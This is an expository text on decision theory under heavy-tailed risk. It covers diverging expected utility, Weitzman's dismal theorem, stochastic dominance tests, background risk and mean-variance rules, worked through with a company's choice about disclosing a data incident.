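Expected utility can diverge even if the analyst starts from an ordinary bell curve. The econometrician John Geweke showed in *A note on some limitations of CRRA utility* (2001) that, for a utility function economists use widely, small changes in the assumed distribution or in prior information can determine whether expected utility exists at all. The function is power utility, also called constant relative risk aversion (CRRA):

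$$u(C) = \frac{C^{1-\eta}}{1-\eta}$$

*C* is consumption, and a larger $\eta$ means greater risk aversion. If $\eta$ is above 1, utility falls towards minus infinity as consumption approaches zero.

With $\eta = 2$, the disutility of consuming *C* is $1/C$, or $e^{-Y}$, where *Y* is the logarithm of *C*. If *Y* is normal with mean $\mu$ and known variance $s^2$, the expected disutility is $e^{-\mu + s^2/2}$, which is finite.

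Usually nobody knows the variance, so the analyst has to estimate it from past data. She averages the normal curves for all possible variances, giving more weight to those that fit the data and her prior beliefs. With a standard prior, the result is a Student-t distribution. It looks much like a normal curve, but its density *f*(*y*) falls only as a power of *y* in the tails, where a normal density falls faster than any exponential. The expected disutility is now

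$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{-y} f(y)\,dy$$

and this is the step at which the expectation diverges. As *y* goes to minus infinity, $e^{-y}$ grows exponentially, while the density shrinks only like $|y|^{-(n+k)}$, where *n* is the number of observations and *k* reflects the prior. The product eventually grows without limit, and so does the area under it.

With more data, the product starts growing only at more extreme losses, but the expectation is still infinite. If $n + k$ is 20 and the mean of *Y* is zero, the product is certain to be growing once *y* falls below −20, where consumption is about two billionths of its normal level. The infinite expectation therefore comes from outcomes that nobody would survive.

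Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, applied the argument to climate policy. He calculated how much consumption people should give up today to secure one extra unit in about two centuries, and the answer was infinite. To make it finite, he put a floor under consumption, representing the death of an individual or the end of civilisation. He tied the floor to the rate at which people trade money against a small risk of death. If a statistical life is worth 100 times annual consumption and $\eta$ is 2, the floor is about 1% of present consumption, and an extra unit at the floor is worth about 10,000 units today. If a statistical life is worth 1,000 times annual consumption, the floor is about 0.1%, and the extra unit is worth about a million. Weitzman's "dismal theorem" states that the amount worth giving up today rises without limit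 as the assumed value of survival does.

He thought the possible damage from climate change was open-ended enough for this to matter. He started from 22 studies that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had cited in 2007 and added an allowance for greenhouse gases escaping from warming soils. This gave what he called "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates": a 5% chance that doubling greenhouse gases would eventually cause more than 10°C of warming, and a 1% chance that it would cause more than 20°C.

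### Nordhaus's criticism

Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, accepted that the choice of distribution matters but argued that the theorem applies only under limited conditions, which do not hold in a wide range of uncertain situations. He also objected to power utility, because it can produce extreme results, and to how Weitzman combined the climate studies.

Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, replied that his concern would remain even if the 5% chance of more than 10°C of warming were really 2%. He also pointed out that Nordhaus used power utility in all his modelling. Nordhaus's results also depended on his assumption about how damage grows with temperature, which he fitted to modest warming and extended to extreme warming. In his models, damage reduces consumption by a fraction. If the harm from warming is instead subtracted from utility as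 a separate term, the optimal emissions cuts in the model are much stricter, even without uncertainty.

Nordhaus has the better case on the infinity, because it disappears if the worst outcome has a finite disutility. But Weitzman's worry about sensitivity remains, because the answer then depends on the disutility of the worst outcome and the probability of coming close to it, and there is little evidence about either. Weitzman allowed an exception where strong prior knowledge limits the total damage, as when a risk affects only a small part of someone's assets, which is true of many business losses.

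### The case for bounded disutility

The continuity axiom of expected utility gives a reason to limit disutility. Suppose a manager finds some lottery infinitely bad. Any mixture of that lottery and a certain outcome of no loss is then infinitely bad too, however small the lottery's probability, so she would prefer a certain loss of one million to every such mixture. Continuity requires her to prefer at least one of these mixtures to the certain loss. She can therefore satisfy the axiom only if no lottery she has to consider is infinitely bad.

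Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane found a further problem. They proved that, with unbounded utilities, a person's preferences cannot always treat variables with the same distribution alike. The St Petersburg game shows why. Let *Z* be a loss of $2^n$ units of disutility with probability $2^{-n}$, and toss one more fair coin. Define *X* as 2*Z* if the coin lands heads and 2 if it lands tails, and define *Y* the other way round. *X* equals 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, and so on, exactly like *Z*, and the same is true of *Y*. But however the coin lands,

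$$X + Y = 2Z + 2$$

Someone who cares only about distributions should be willing to swap one *Z* for *X* and another for *Y*, but the two swaps together leave her 2 units worse off for certain. The proof assumes that a person who is indifferent between two variables is also indifferent between their difference and the status quo, and that she prefers one option to another if it is better by a fixed amount in every state. A manager who accepts both assumptions and wants to rank options by their loss distributions alone therefore has reason to bound her disutility.

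Ñíguez, Paya and colleagues (2012) note in *On the stability of the constant relative risk aversion (CRRA) utility* that Geweke's result does not apply to bounded utility, but they prefer to keep power utility and change the distribution. They replace the Student-t with a normal curve multiplied by a polynomial, which makes the expectation finite. Weitzman's objection applies here too, because we cannot tell from observations of ordinary times that the extreme tail is thin. Ikefuji, Laeven and colleagues derive necessary and sufficient conditions on the utility function for a cost-benefit analysis to avoid this fragility, and power utility does not meet them.

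For a company, bankruptcy provides a natural bound. Suppose the manager keeps her curve $d(x) = (x/50)^2$ up to 50 million, where the company fails, and treats all larger losses as equally bad. With the Pareto version of the losses, Secret's expected disutility rises from 0.0260 to 0.0388, while Publish's and Partial's stay the same. Publish still ranks first and Secret last, and raising the ceiling above 50 million never changes the order. However, the ceiling does affect how much she should pay to escape the risk. Secret is as bad as a certain loss of 9.8 million if the ceiling is 50 million, but 39.2 million if it is 500 million. The lower ceiling may suit the shareholders, who can lose no more than the company is worth, but customers whose data has leaked may keep suffering losses after the company fails.

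A manager who rejects any ceiling can sometimes still compare two options whose expected disutilities are both infinite. Chen and Wang suggest subtracting the disutilities of the two losses at each quantile before averaging, so that only the difference needs a definite sign. At every level above 50 million, Secret's exceedance probability is 3.2 times Partial's. The average difference is therefore infinite and against Secret, so Partial ranks above it. Publish ranks above both because its losses never exceed 10 million.

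### Sharing losses can make them worse

Companies often share large risks, but this can leave them worse off when the losses have infinite means. Chen, Embrechts and Wang (2022), in *An unexpected stochastic dominance*, compared keeping one Pareto loss with holding shares, adding up to one, in several independent losses with the same distribution. If the tail index is 1 or less, the shared loss is more likely than the single loss to exceed any given level above the minimum. Keeping the single loss is therefore better by first-order stochastic dominance, a ranking that everyone who prefers smaller losses can accept.

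Suppose two companies each face an independent loss with $P(L > x) = 1/x$, in millions, and agree to split the total equally. Alone, each has a 10% chance of losing at least 10 million. Under the agreement, each pays at least 10 million whenever either of the original losses is at least 19 million, because the other is at least 1 million. The chance of that is

$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{19}\right)^2 = 10.2\%$$

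which is already above 10%. Adding the cases in which both losses are moderately large brings the total to 11.5%. Sharing halves the impact of a company's own disaster, but exposes it to the other company's disasters as well, and with tails this heavy the second effect is larger.

Chen and colleagues proved that this never happens when the losses have a finite mean, unless the losses are always equal, in which case sharing changes nothing. They also note that a risk-averse person with unbounded disutility has infinite expected disutility under both arrangements, so it gives her no reason to refuse the agreement.

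Limits on liability do not always restore the benefit of sharing. According to *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024), the dominance still holds after any increasing transformation of the final position. Sharing is therefore still worse if bankruptcy caps each company's total payment, even though the cap makes every mean finite. The result need not hold if a cap applies to each loss before the companies pool them, as an insurance policy limit does.

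Mathematicians knew special cases earlier. *Diversification and Stochastic Dominance* (2025) cites one from 2002, for two losses with a tail index of 1/2. *Risk sharing for background risk models with infinite mean* (2026) reports that several papers have since extended the result to other distributions and to dependent losses.

### Which other rules need finite moments?

Many alternatives to expected utility also fail on losses this heavy-tailed. The *k*-th moment of a Pareto loss is finite only if the tail index is greater than *k*, so a rule that uses the variance needs an index above 2. The ranking proposed by Rass and colleagues compares the *k*-th moments for all large *k*, so it applies to a Pareto loss only if the loss is capped.

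Expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst few per cent of cases, is infinite whenever the mean loss is infinite. For the loss with $P(L > x) = 1/x$, the average over the worst 5% of cases is 236 if losses are capped at one million and 375 if they are capped at one billion.

Quantiles are always finite. The 95% quantile of that loss is 20 under either cap, and an analyst can estimate it without knowing anything about losses a thousand times larger. In the Pareto version of the company's choice, the 95% quantiles are 1 million for Secret, 10 million for Publish and 12 million for Partial, the same as with the original losses. A manager who relied on these quantiles would keep the incident secret however much a leak might cost, because the chance of a leak is only 4%.

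## Stochastic dominance, the ranking on which utility functions agree

Stochastic dominance compares two loss distributions directly. Sometimes the comparison shows that everyone with a certain kind of disutility curve must prefer the same one, so the manager doesn't have to ask each director about gambles to find out whether they agree. Often it shows that people with such curves can disagree, and then dominance gives no ranking.

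### First-order dominance

Option A first-order dominates option B if A is never more likely than B to exceed a given loss, and is less likely to exceed at least one:

$$P(A > x) \le P(B > x) \quad \text{for every } x$$

One option can stochastically dominate another without turning out better in every state of the world. Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, describes two tickets for one toss of a fair coin. The first pays 1 dollar on heads and the second pays 2 dollars on tails. The second dominates because it has the same chance of paying at least 1 dollar and a better chance of paying 2, although its holder does worse if the coin lands heads.

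Economists know the main theorems from two papers of 1969, one by Josef Hadar and William Russell and the other by Giora Hanoch and Haim Levy. The first theorem says that A first-order dominates B exactly when they have different distributions and no increasing disutility curve gives A the higher expected disutility, leaving aside curves for which the expectations do not exist. To see why, write expected disutility in terms of the slope of the curve, $d'(x)$:

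$$E(d(L)) = d(0) + \int_0^\infty d'(x)\,P(L > x)\,dx$$

The slope of an increasing curve is never negative, so lower exceedance probabilities mean a lower total. Conversely, if B is less likely than A to exceed some level, a manager who cares only about staying below that level will prefer B, so one such level is enough to break the agreement.

First-order dominance does not rank any two of the company's three options. Publish always costs more than 5 million, while Secret does so 4% of the time and Partial 20%. But Publish never costs more than 10 million, and the other two sometimes do. Secret is less likely than Partial to cost more than 5 million, but it has a 4% chance of costing more than 20 million, against 1% for Partial.

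### Second-order dominance

We can rank more pairs if we consider only managers who are not risk-seeking, for whom each further million of loss hurts at least as much as the last. The test uses the stop-loss value, $E(\max(L-t,\,0))$, which is the average amount by which the loss exceeds a level *t*, counting the excess as zero when the loss is smaller. An insurer who paid everything above a deductible of *t* would have to charge this much to break even on average. Loss A second-order dominates loss B if A's stop-loss value is no higher than B's at any *t* and lower at some *t*.

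The second theorem says that this happens exactly when the distributions differ and no increasing convex disutility curve gives A the higher expected disutility. For a smooth curve,

$$E(d(L)) = d(0) + d'(0)\,E(L) + \int_0^\infty d''(t)\,E(\max(L-t,\,0))\,dt$$

Here $d''(t)$ measures how quickly the curve steepens at *t*, and for a convex curve it is never negative. Risk-averse managers therefore all use the same stop-loss values and differ only in the weights they give them.

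In 1970 Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz explained what the test means for two distributions with the same mean. A dominates B if B is distributed like A plus noise, where the noise averages zero whatever value A takes. For example, a leak that costs 30 or 50 million with equal probability is a noisier version of one that costs exactly 40 million, so every risk-averse manager prefers the certain 40 million. These managers would also agree with Rass and colleagues about the two normal distributions with mean 5, because the one with the smaller variance dominates.

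The company's options are harder to compare. The table gives their stop-loss values in millions of euros.

| Level *t* | Publish | Partial | Secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.40 | 4.38 | 2.56 |
| 12 | 0 | 0.38 | 1.12 |
| 40 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |

At *t* = 0 the stop-loss value is the mean, so Publish is the worst option in the first row and the best in the second. Secret has a lower mean and a lower worst loss than Partial, but it does not dominate Partial, because Partial has the lower stop-loss value for every *t* between about 7.4 and 36.7 million. This is also why the ranking of the two options reversed twice as the exponential curve became more risk-averse.

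### When the chance of a leak is in doubt

Second-order dominance can still help if the manager doubts the 4% figure. The mean loss from Secret rises with the chance of a leak, and when that chance is about 13.8%, it equals the mean loss from Publish, 6.40 million. At that chance or higher, Publish second-order dominates Secret. If all the directors are risk-averse and put the chance at 14% or more, they can rule out secrecy without specifying their utility curves.

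In *Playing It Safe*, Pease and Whitmeyer (2026) call one action safer than another if the set of probabilities at which a person prefers it never shrinks as she becomes more risk-averse. The test for this requires no probabilities. It pairs every state in which the first action does better with every state in which the second does. In each pair, both losses from the first action must lie between the two losses from the second.

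Publish can cost 6 or 10 million, and Secret can cost 1 or 40 million. Publish is safer than Secret because both of its possible costs lie between Secret's. Publish is also safer than Partial, but neither Partial nor Secret is safer than the other. If one director prefers Publish to Secret, every more risk-averse director who accepts the same probabilities must prefer it too. Pease and Whitmeyer also prove that the safer action second-order dominates the other whenever its average result is at least as good.

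### A simulated malware outbreak

Rass and colleagues give an example in which the two tests produce different results. In the simulation, malware spread through a network of 20 computers, with 1,000 runs for each of two configurations. The table, calculated from their data, shows in how many runs the malware infected more than a given number of computers.

| Computers infected | Configuration 1 | Configuration 2 |
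|---|---|---|
| More than 4 | 996 | 1,000 |
| More than 5 | 991 | 997 |
| More than 9 | 972 | 974 |
| More than 10 | 966 | 949 |
| More than 15 | 772 | 501 |
| All 20 | 37 | 10 |

Configuration 2 looks clearly better than configuration 1 but does not first-order dominate it. Its average outbreak infects 15.2 computers, against 16.6 under configuration 1, and it has far fewer of the largest outbreaks. However, four runs under configuration 1 stopped at four computers or fewer, while every run under configuration 2 infected at least five. An administrator who cared only about stopping the malware before it reached a fifth computer would therefore prefer configuration 1.

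Configuration 2 does second-order dominate, so it is the better choice for anyone who thinks each further infection is at least as bad as the last. The tail order, which compares distributions from the worst loss down, also ranks it higher.

The exception at the lower end may be due to chance. Nine runs under configuration 1 and three under configuration 2 ended with five or fewer infections. If outbreaks this small were equally likely under both, twelve of them would still split at least this unevenly about 15% of the time. Statisticians have formal methods for judging dominance from samples, including those in *Tests for almost stochastic dominance* (2024).

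### Allowing small exceptions

In 2002 Moshe Leshno and Haim Levy proposed ignoring exceptions to dominance that are small enough. A's exceedance curve is higher than B's wherever A is more likely to exceed a given loss, which counts against A. If the area between the curves there is at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the total area between them, A almost first-order dominates B. The analyst chooses $\varepsilon$, which must be less than one half. For configuration 2 the share is 1.3%.

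*Almost Dominance* (2023) restates a matching theorem about utility functions that Leshno and Levy proved. For losses, A almost dominates B exactly when A is at least as good for everyone whose disutility curve is at most $1/\varepsilon - 1$ times as steep at any point as at any other. With the malware, everyone should therefore choose configuration 2 unless they think some infections are more than about 75 times as bad as others.

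Their version of almost second-order dominance contained an error. In 2013 Larry Tzeng, Rachel Huang and Pai-Ta Shih published a counterexample to its theorem and changed the definition so that the theorem held.

A more serious weakness for risk management is that almost first-order dominance depends on the size of an exception but not on whether the exception involves small losses or ruinous ones. If the chance of a leak were 0.4% instead of 4%, the share of the area that counts against Secret in a comparison with Publish would be 2.2%. That is not much larger than the share for the malware, but it comes entirely from a loss that would bankrupt the company. An analyst who allowed exceptions of up to 3% would say that Secret almost dominates Publish, disregarding the directors who fear bankruptcy most.

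Fractional-degree dominance avoids this problem. Alfred Müller, Marco Scarsini, Ilia Tsetlin and Robert Winkler introduced it in 2017 as a range of rules between first-order and second-order dominance. The analyst chooses a number $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 and considers every disutility curve that satisfies

$$\gamma\, d'(x) \le d'(y) \quad \text{whenever } x < y$$

With $\gamma = 0$ this allows every increasing curve, and with $\gamma = 1$ only the convex ones. For $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, the curve may flatten somewhat as losses grow but may steepen without limit, so the rule never excludes people for being too afraid of large losses.

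To apply the test, the analyst works down from the largest loss. For each loss level, the area above that level that counts against A must be at most $\gamma$ times the area above it that counts in A's favour. Configuration 2 passes if $\gamma$ is at least 0.0134. Secret never passes against Publish, however unlikely a leak is, because nothing counts in its favour at losses above 10 million.

### Adding the company's other risks

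Besides the incident, the company faces uncertain sales, exchange rates and lawsuits. Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz (2018), in *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise*, proved that such background risk can create dominance. If loss *A* has a lower mean than loss *B*, then for some independent random amount *Z*, *A* + *Z* first-order dominates *B* + *Z*. If the means are equal and *A* has the smaller variance, some independent *Z* produces second-order dominance.

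The first result looks surprising, since the same noise affects both options. If *Z* has density *g*, then

$$P(B+Z > x) - P(A+Z > x) = \int \left[P(B>y) - P(A>y)\right] g(x-y)\,dy$$

Without *g*, the integral would be the difference between the means, which favours A. If the noise is spread so widely that *g* hardly varies over the range of possible losses from A and B, the integral keeps the same sign. The difficult part of the proof is showing that this holds for every *x* at once, including *x* far out in the tails.

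Suppose that the company's other results differ from its forecast by an independent amount with a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and exponential tails. If the standard deviation is 25 million, Secret first-order dominates both Publish and Partial. The chance of losing more than the 30 million the company has in the bank is 4% for Secret and zero for Publish from the incident alone, but 12.2% for Secret and 13.2% for Publish with the background risk included. The company now often comes close to bankruptcy for other reasons, and the extra 5 million or more that publishing usually costs bankrupts it more often than a leak does.

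Normal noise could never have this effect, however large its variance. A manager with the exponential curve $e^{aL}$ calculates

$$E(e^{a(L+Z)}) = E(e^{aL})\,E(e^{aZ})$$

so independent noise multiplies the expected disutility of every option by the same factor. If the factor is finite, her ranking stays the same, and a sufficiently cautious manager still prefers Publish. In the Laplace example the factor is infinite when *a* is above about 0.057, while only managers whose *a* is above about 0.061 preferred Publish to Secret in the first place. The theorem ignores them because their expected disutility is now infinite for every option. The unanimity therefore comes partly from leaving out the most cautious people.

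Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2020), in *Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion*, show that the tails do not need to be thick if limited liability limits how far a person's wealth can fall. They also calculate how much background risk is enough to make a gamble worth accepting under first-order dominance. Anyone who respects first-order dominance must accept an even chance of winning 11 dollars or losing 10 if the rest of her wealth has a Laplace distribution with a standard deviation of at least 156 dollars. For an even chance of winning 550 dollars or losing 500, the figure is 7,785 dollars. An investor with 100,000 dollars in an American share index fund faces a standard deviation of about twice that over a year.

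Yet people often refuse such gambles. In a survey by Nicholas Barberis, Ming Huang and Richard Thaler, 71% of a group of bank clients with a median wealth above 10 million dollars turned down a hypothetical version of the 550-dollar gamble. Mu and colleagues conclude that no theory of choice can explain refusals like these if people respect dominance and take realistic background risk into account. People probably refuse because they judge each gamble separately from their other risks.

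A company should consider its risks together, but the result applies only if the background risk is independent of the option it chooses. If a leak also led banks to withdraw credit, the calculation that favours Secret would no longer be valid.

### Dominance as a complete decision rule

Most decision theorists agree that nobody should choose a dominated option. Tarsney proposes that this is the only requirement, so a person may choose any option that no available alternative first-order dominates. Without background risk, his rule permits almost anything. The company could choose any of its three options, and a rescuer could prefer a 51% chance of saving 10 lives to a 50% chance of saving 1,000.

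The rule becomes much stricter for people who care about the total amount of good in the world. They don't know what that total will be apart from their own choice, which Tarsney treats as background uncertainty. In one example, a person's uncertainty about the background total has a Laplace distribution, and she is 95% sure that the total is between minus 500 and plus 500, measured in lives. She can accept a gamble with a 50% chance of causing one death and a chance *p* of saving two lives. The gamble saves lives on average when *p* is above 25%, and dominance requires her to accept it when *p* is above 25.2%.

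For a long shot with a possible gain of 2,000 lives, by contrast, the expected number saved is positive when *p* is above 0.025%, but dominance doesn't require her to accept unless *p* is above 0.3%. *Exceeding Expectations* gives a rule of thumb for choosing between saving a few lives for certain and taking a tiny chance of saving vastly more. She divides the number of lives she can save for certain by the interquartile range of the background total, which is the width of its middle half. If the chance of success is well below this ratio, she may refuse the long shot, however many lives it could save. With 10 lives and a range of a billion, the ratio is one in 100 million.

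This makes her obligations depend on matters her choice cannot affect. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) argues that people who refuse such long shots must accept problems of this kind, including rankings that depend on events in ancient Egypt. Under Tarsney's rule, if archaeologists made her less uncertain about how well the ancient Egyptians lived, she might become free to refuse a gamble she previously had to accept.

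This is hard to avoid completely, however. Kosonen notes in *Expected Value Fanaticism* that stochastic dominance is inconsistent with separability, the principle that unaffected matters should not change a ranking. The losses *X*, *Y* and *Z* from the St Petersburg example show the conflict. If two distant places each face *Z*, replacing it with *X* in one and *Y* in the other leaves each place's loss distribution unchanged, so by separability the world is no worse. But the total loss always rises by 2, so dominance ranks the change as worse. Anyone who applies dominance to gambles like this has to give up separability, whether or not she accepts Tarsney's rule.

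Another objection is that Tarsney's rule can permit a plan that gives every person affected a worse prospect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* compares two ways of helping a group of *n* people. The first is certain to help one person chosen at random, and the second has a 1 in *n* chance of helping all of them, each by slightly more. Each person has the same chance of being helped under either plan but would gain more under the second. Yet Tarsney's rule permits the first plan if *n* is large enough compared with the background uncertainty.

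Others may worry that the rule is too demanding, because with enough background uncertainty it requires people to accept some gambles whose chance of success is one in a billion or less. Tarsney accepts this consequence because he thinks the arguments for dominance are much stronger than our intuitions about tiny probabilities. If a long shot turns out to be dominant, he considers that a good reason to take it.

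## Rules that trade average loss against a measure of spread

Stochastic dominance gives the company no ranking of its three options. A mean-risk rule always gives one, because it reduces each option to a single score, the mean loss plus a penalty for spread:

$$E(L) + \lambda\, r(L)$$

Here $r(L)$ measures how much the loss varies, and $\lambda$ is a positive number that the manager chooses to express how much she dislikes variation. The option with the lowest score is best. Harry Markowitz introduced the best-known rule of this kind in 1952 for choosing investment portfolios, using variance as the measure of spread. Cesarone, Corradini and Giunta (2026) write in *Semivariance and Semivolatility in Portfolio Selection* that variance is still the standard benchmark in most portfolio models because it keeps the calculations manageable.

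The variance grows with the square of the losses. If the manager adds 0.05 times the variance to the mean, Secret ranks first and Publish last, but doubling every loss would reverse the ranking. The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, grows in proportion to the losses, so adding a multiple of it to the mean gives the same ranking at any scale. It is 1.20 million euros for Publish, 6.03 million for Partial and 7.64 million for Secret. The table shows the mean plus $\lambda$ times the standard deviation for three values of $\lambda$, in millions of euros.

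| $\lambda$ | Publish | Partial | Secret | Order, best first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 6.70 | 5.89 | 4.47 | Secret, Partial, Publish |
| 0.5 | 7.00 | 7.40 | 6.38 | Secret, Publish, Partial |
| 1 | 7.60 | 10.41 | 10.20 | Publish, Secret, Partial |

A sure loss has no spread, so each score is also a certainty equivalent. Publish ranks above Secret once $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.6. A manager with a $\lambda$ of 0.6 considers an even chance of losing 10 million or nothing as bad as a sure loss of 8 million. With the exponential curves from earlier, a director would publish once she considered that gamble as bad as a sure loss of 5.75 million, because those curves give a rare, very large loss more weight than the standard deviation does.

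Before settling on $\lambda$, the manager can discard any option if another has a lower mean loss without a higher standard deviation, or a lower standard deviation without a higher mean loss. The remaining options form the efficient frontier. If an investor plots every portfolio she could buy, with standard deviation on the horizontal axis and mean return on the vertical axis, the portfolios fill a bullet-shaped region whose upper edge is the frontier. She then picks the point on that edge that best suits her trade-off. All three of the company's options are on its frontier, since each reduction in the mean loss brings a larger standard deviation. Yet no value of $\lambda$ puts Partial first, because Secret beats it whenever $\lambda$ is below about 1.13 and Publish beats it whenever $\lambda$ is above about 0.42. A manager who only tried different values of $\lambda$ would never find Partial,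 even if she would have liked it as a compromise.

### Penalising a chance of escape

Nobody should choose a sure loss of 10 million over a gamble with a 90% chance of losing 10 million and a 10% chance of losing nothing. But with $\lambda = 1$, the rule ranks the sure loss as better. The gamble has a mean loss of 9 million and a standard deviation of 3 million, so it scores 12, while the sure loss scores 10. The 10% chance of losing nothing lowers the mean by 1 million but adds 3 million to the penalty.

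A smaller $\lambda$ does not remove the problem. If the chance of escape is *q*, the sure loss gets the better score whenever

$$q < \frac{\lambda^2}{1+\lambda^2}$$

The limit is 50% when $\lambda$ is 1, 5.9% when it is 0.25, and above zero for every positive $\lambda$. If the rule uses the variance instead of the standard deviation, the mistake occurs whenever $\lambda x(1-q)$ is greater than 1, where *x* is the size of the loss. A large enough loss will therefore cause it for any positive $\lambda$.

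The company could make this mistake with an ordinary option. Suppose a rival's scandal might distract the press, giving publishing a 1% chance of costing nothing, an 89% chance of costing 6 million and a 10% chance of costing 10 million. This option is better than the original Publish, but with $\lambda = 1$ its score rises from 7.60 to 7.70.

Cox (2008), in *Why Risk Is Not Variance*, proved the corresponding result for gains without using the axioms of expected utility. If a person's trade-off between mean and variance follows a continuous, rising curve that starts where both are zero, she must reject some prospects that offer a chance of gain and no chance of loss. Cox gives this as a reason safety and reliability engineers define risk by probabilities and consequences instead of variance.

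The Norwegian insurance theorist Karl Borch made a broader argument in 1969, which Johnstone and Lindley (2013) reconstruct in *Mean-Variance and Expected Utility*. Suppose an investor says she is indifferent between any investment with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 15 and any with a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 25. She is then offered two lottery tickets, each decided by a coin toss. The first pays 25 or costs her 5, and the second pays 45 or costs her 5. The tickets have the means and standard deviations she named, so she should be indifferent between them, but the second is better because it offers a larger gain for the same possible loss.

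Borch gave formulas that produce such a pair for any two combinations whose means and standard deviations both differ. The tickets share one outcome, *x*, and differ only in the other, which has probability *p*. If *s* is the difference between the two means divided by the difference between the two standard deviations, the formulas simplify to

$$x = \mu_1 - s\,\sigma_1, \qquad p = \frac{s^2}{1+s^2}$$

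Publish and Secret tie when $\lambda$ is about 0.6. We can construct two gambles, one with Publish's mean and standard deviation and one with Secret's, that each have a 74% chance of losing 7.1 million. In the remaining cases, the gamble matching Secret gains 10.3 million and the one matching Publish loses 4.4 million. A manager who judged only by mean and standard deviation would have to call these two gambles equally good.

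Borch concluded that nobody can draw indifference curves for mean and variance, and he told his students that such analysis "must not be taken seriously and applied in practice". Johnstone and Lindley think the claim about curves is too strong. The tickets show that a manager cannot reasonably be indifferent between all pairs of investments with the given means and variances, but she may be indifferent between some of them. Mean-variance rules can therefore be sound if something rules out the pairs between which she cannot reasonably be indifferent, or if her disutility has a special form.

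### When mean and variance are enough

That special form is a quadratic curve. The manager whose disutility is $d(x) = (x/50)^2$ has an expected disutility of

$$\frac{E(L)^2 + \sigma^2}{2500}$$

so she needs to know only the mean and variance of each option. For Publish, this gives 42.4 divided by 2,500, or 0.0170, as before. She also avoids the mistake with the sure loss, because she squares the mean. The sure loss of 10 million comes to 100, and the gamble to 81 plus 9, or 90. Adding a multiple of the variance to the mean itself, without the square, does not correspond to any disutility curve.

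Quadratic utility is less convenient for investors, because its usual form, $2ax - x^2$, rises until wealth reaches *a* and then falls, so beyond that point the investor would rather have less money. Whelan (2026), in *A Simple Expected-Utility Foundation for Mean-Variance Portfolio Choice*, adds that it makes people more averse to risking a given share of their wealth as they get richer. The company avoids the first problem as long as none of its options can make a profit. If one could, a profit of 10 million would be as bad as a loss of 10 million on the manager's curve.

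Mean and variance are also enough for every disutility curve if the options have elliptical distributions. This family includes the normal distribution, and its members have the same shape, differing only in centre and spread. The mean and standard deviation therefore determine the whole distribution, and Borch's lottery tickets cannot occur. The company's options do not meet this condition because their distributions have quite different shapes.

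Outside these two cases, mean-variance is an approximation. For each of the company's options, the table compares the value from the earlier formula for normal distributions, $E(L) + a\sigma^2/2$, with the exact certainty equivalent under the exponential curve, in millions of euros.

| *a* | Calculation | Publish | Partial | Secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | Exact | 6.41 | 4.83 | 3.31 |
| 0.02 | Mean-variance | 6.41 | 4.74 | 3.14 |
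| 0.1 | Exact | 6.48 | 11.29 | 11.77 |
| 0.1 | Mean-variance | 6.47 | 6.20 | 5.48 |

The approximation is good for the less cautious manager but reverses the whole ranking for the more cautious one. The formula leaves out the third and higher moments, which account for most of her dislike of a loss of 40 or 50 million.

Mean-variance rules work much better for investment portfolios. According to *Mean‐Variance Versus Direct Utility Maximization* (1984), Haim Levy and Markowitz showed that, for various utility functions and real returns, an investor who knew only the means and variances could typically do very well. Aivazian, Callen and Krinsky, in *Mean-Variance Utility Functions and the Demand for Risky Assets*, credit that work with rescuing mean-variance analysis from the "limbo" where Borch and others had put it. *Mean-Variance Approximations to Expected Logarithmic Utility* used historical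 security returns to compare portfolios chosen by mean and variance with those that maximised the expected logarithm of wealth. In many cases the two were virtually identical.

Whelan approximates utility around the wealth an investor would have from holding only the risk-free asset. He obtains Markowitz's mix of risky assets without assuming quadratic utility or elliptical returns. He then adds the third-order term and calculates portfolios from American returns between July 1926 and February 2026. The added term changes the share of stocks in a portfolio of stocks and bonds by less than 2 percentage points, and the weights of ten industries by at most about 4 points. But it increases the total amount invested in risky assets, by 8 to 14% in the portfolio of stocks and bonds.

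Markowitz (2014), in *Mean–variance approximations to expected utility*, complained that critics of his theory mistake sufficient conditions for necessary ones. This fairly defends using the theory for investors, whose monthly gains and losses are usually small compared with their wealth, but a company that could lose more than its cash in a single leak cannot rely on the same evidence.

### Counting only the losses above the mean

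The standard deviation penalises a surprisingly small loss as much as a surprisingly large one. Markowitz himself suggested in 1959 that investors might count only the bad surprises. For losses, this means replacing the standard deviation with an upper semideviation. The simplest is the absolute semideviation, the average amount by which the loss exceeds its own mean:

$$\delta(L) = E(\max(L - E(L),\, 0))$$

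Ogryczak and Ruszczyński (1999), in *From stochastic dominance to mean-risk models*, proved that a rule of this kind respects second-order dominance as long as $\lambda$ is at most 1. This means that if every risk-averse manager prefers A to B, B never scores better than A. They worked with gains and counted shortfalls below the mean, but their result carries over directly to losses above the mean.

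With $\lambda = 1$ the proof is short. The score $E(L) + \delta(L)$ equals $E(\max(L,\,E(L)))$, the average loss after raising every loss below the mean up to the mean. If A second-order dominates B, its mean $\mu_A$ is no higher than $\mu_B$, and its stop-loss value is no higher at any level. So

$$E(\max(A,\mu_A)) \;\le\; E(\max(A,\mu_B)) \;\le\; E(\max(B,\mu_B))$$

The first step raises A's small losses to a higher floor, and the second uses the stop-loss values at $\mu_B$. When $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1, the score is a weighted average of this quantity and the mean, and B cannot do better than A on either.

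The gamble with a 10% chance of escaping a loss of 10 million now scores 9 plus 0.9, or 9.9, so it correctly ranks as better than the sure loss. With $\lambda = 1.2$ it would score 10.08 and again wrongly rank as worse. As the chance of escape shrinks, this error occurs at values of $\lambda$ ever closer to 1, so the limit cannot be higher than 1.

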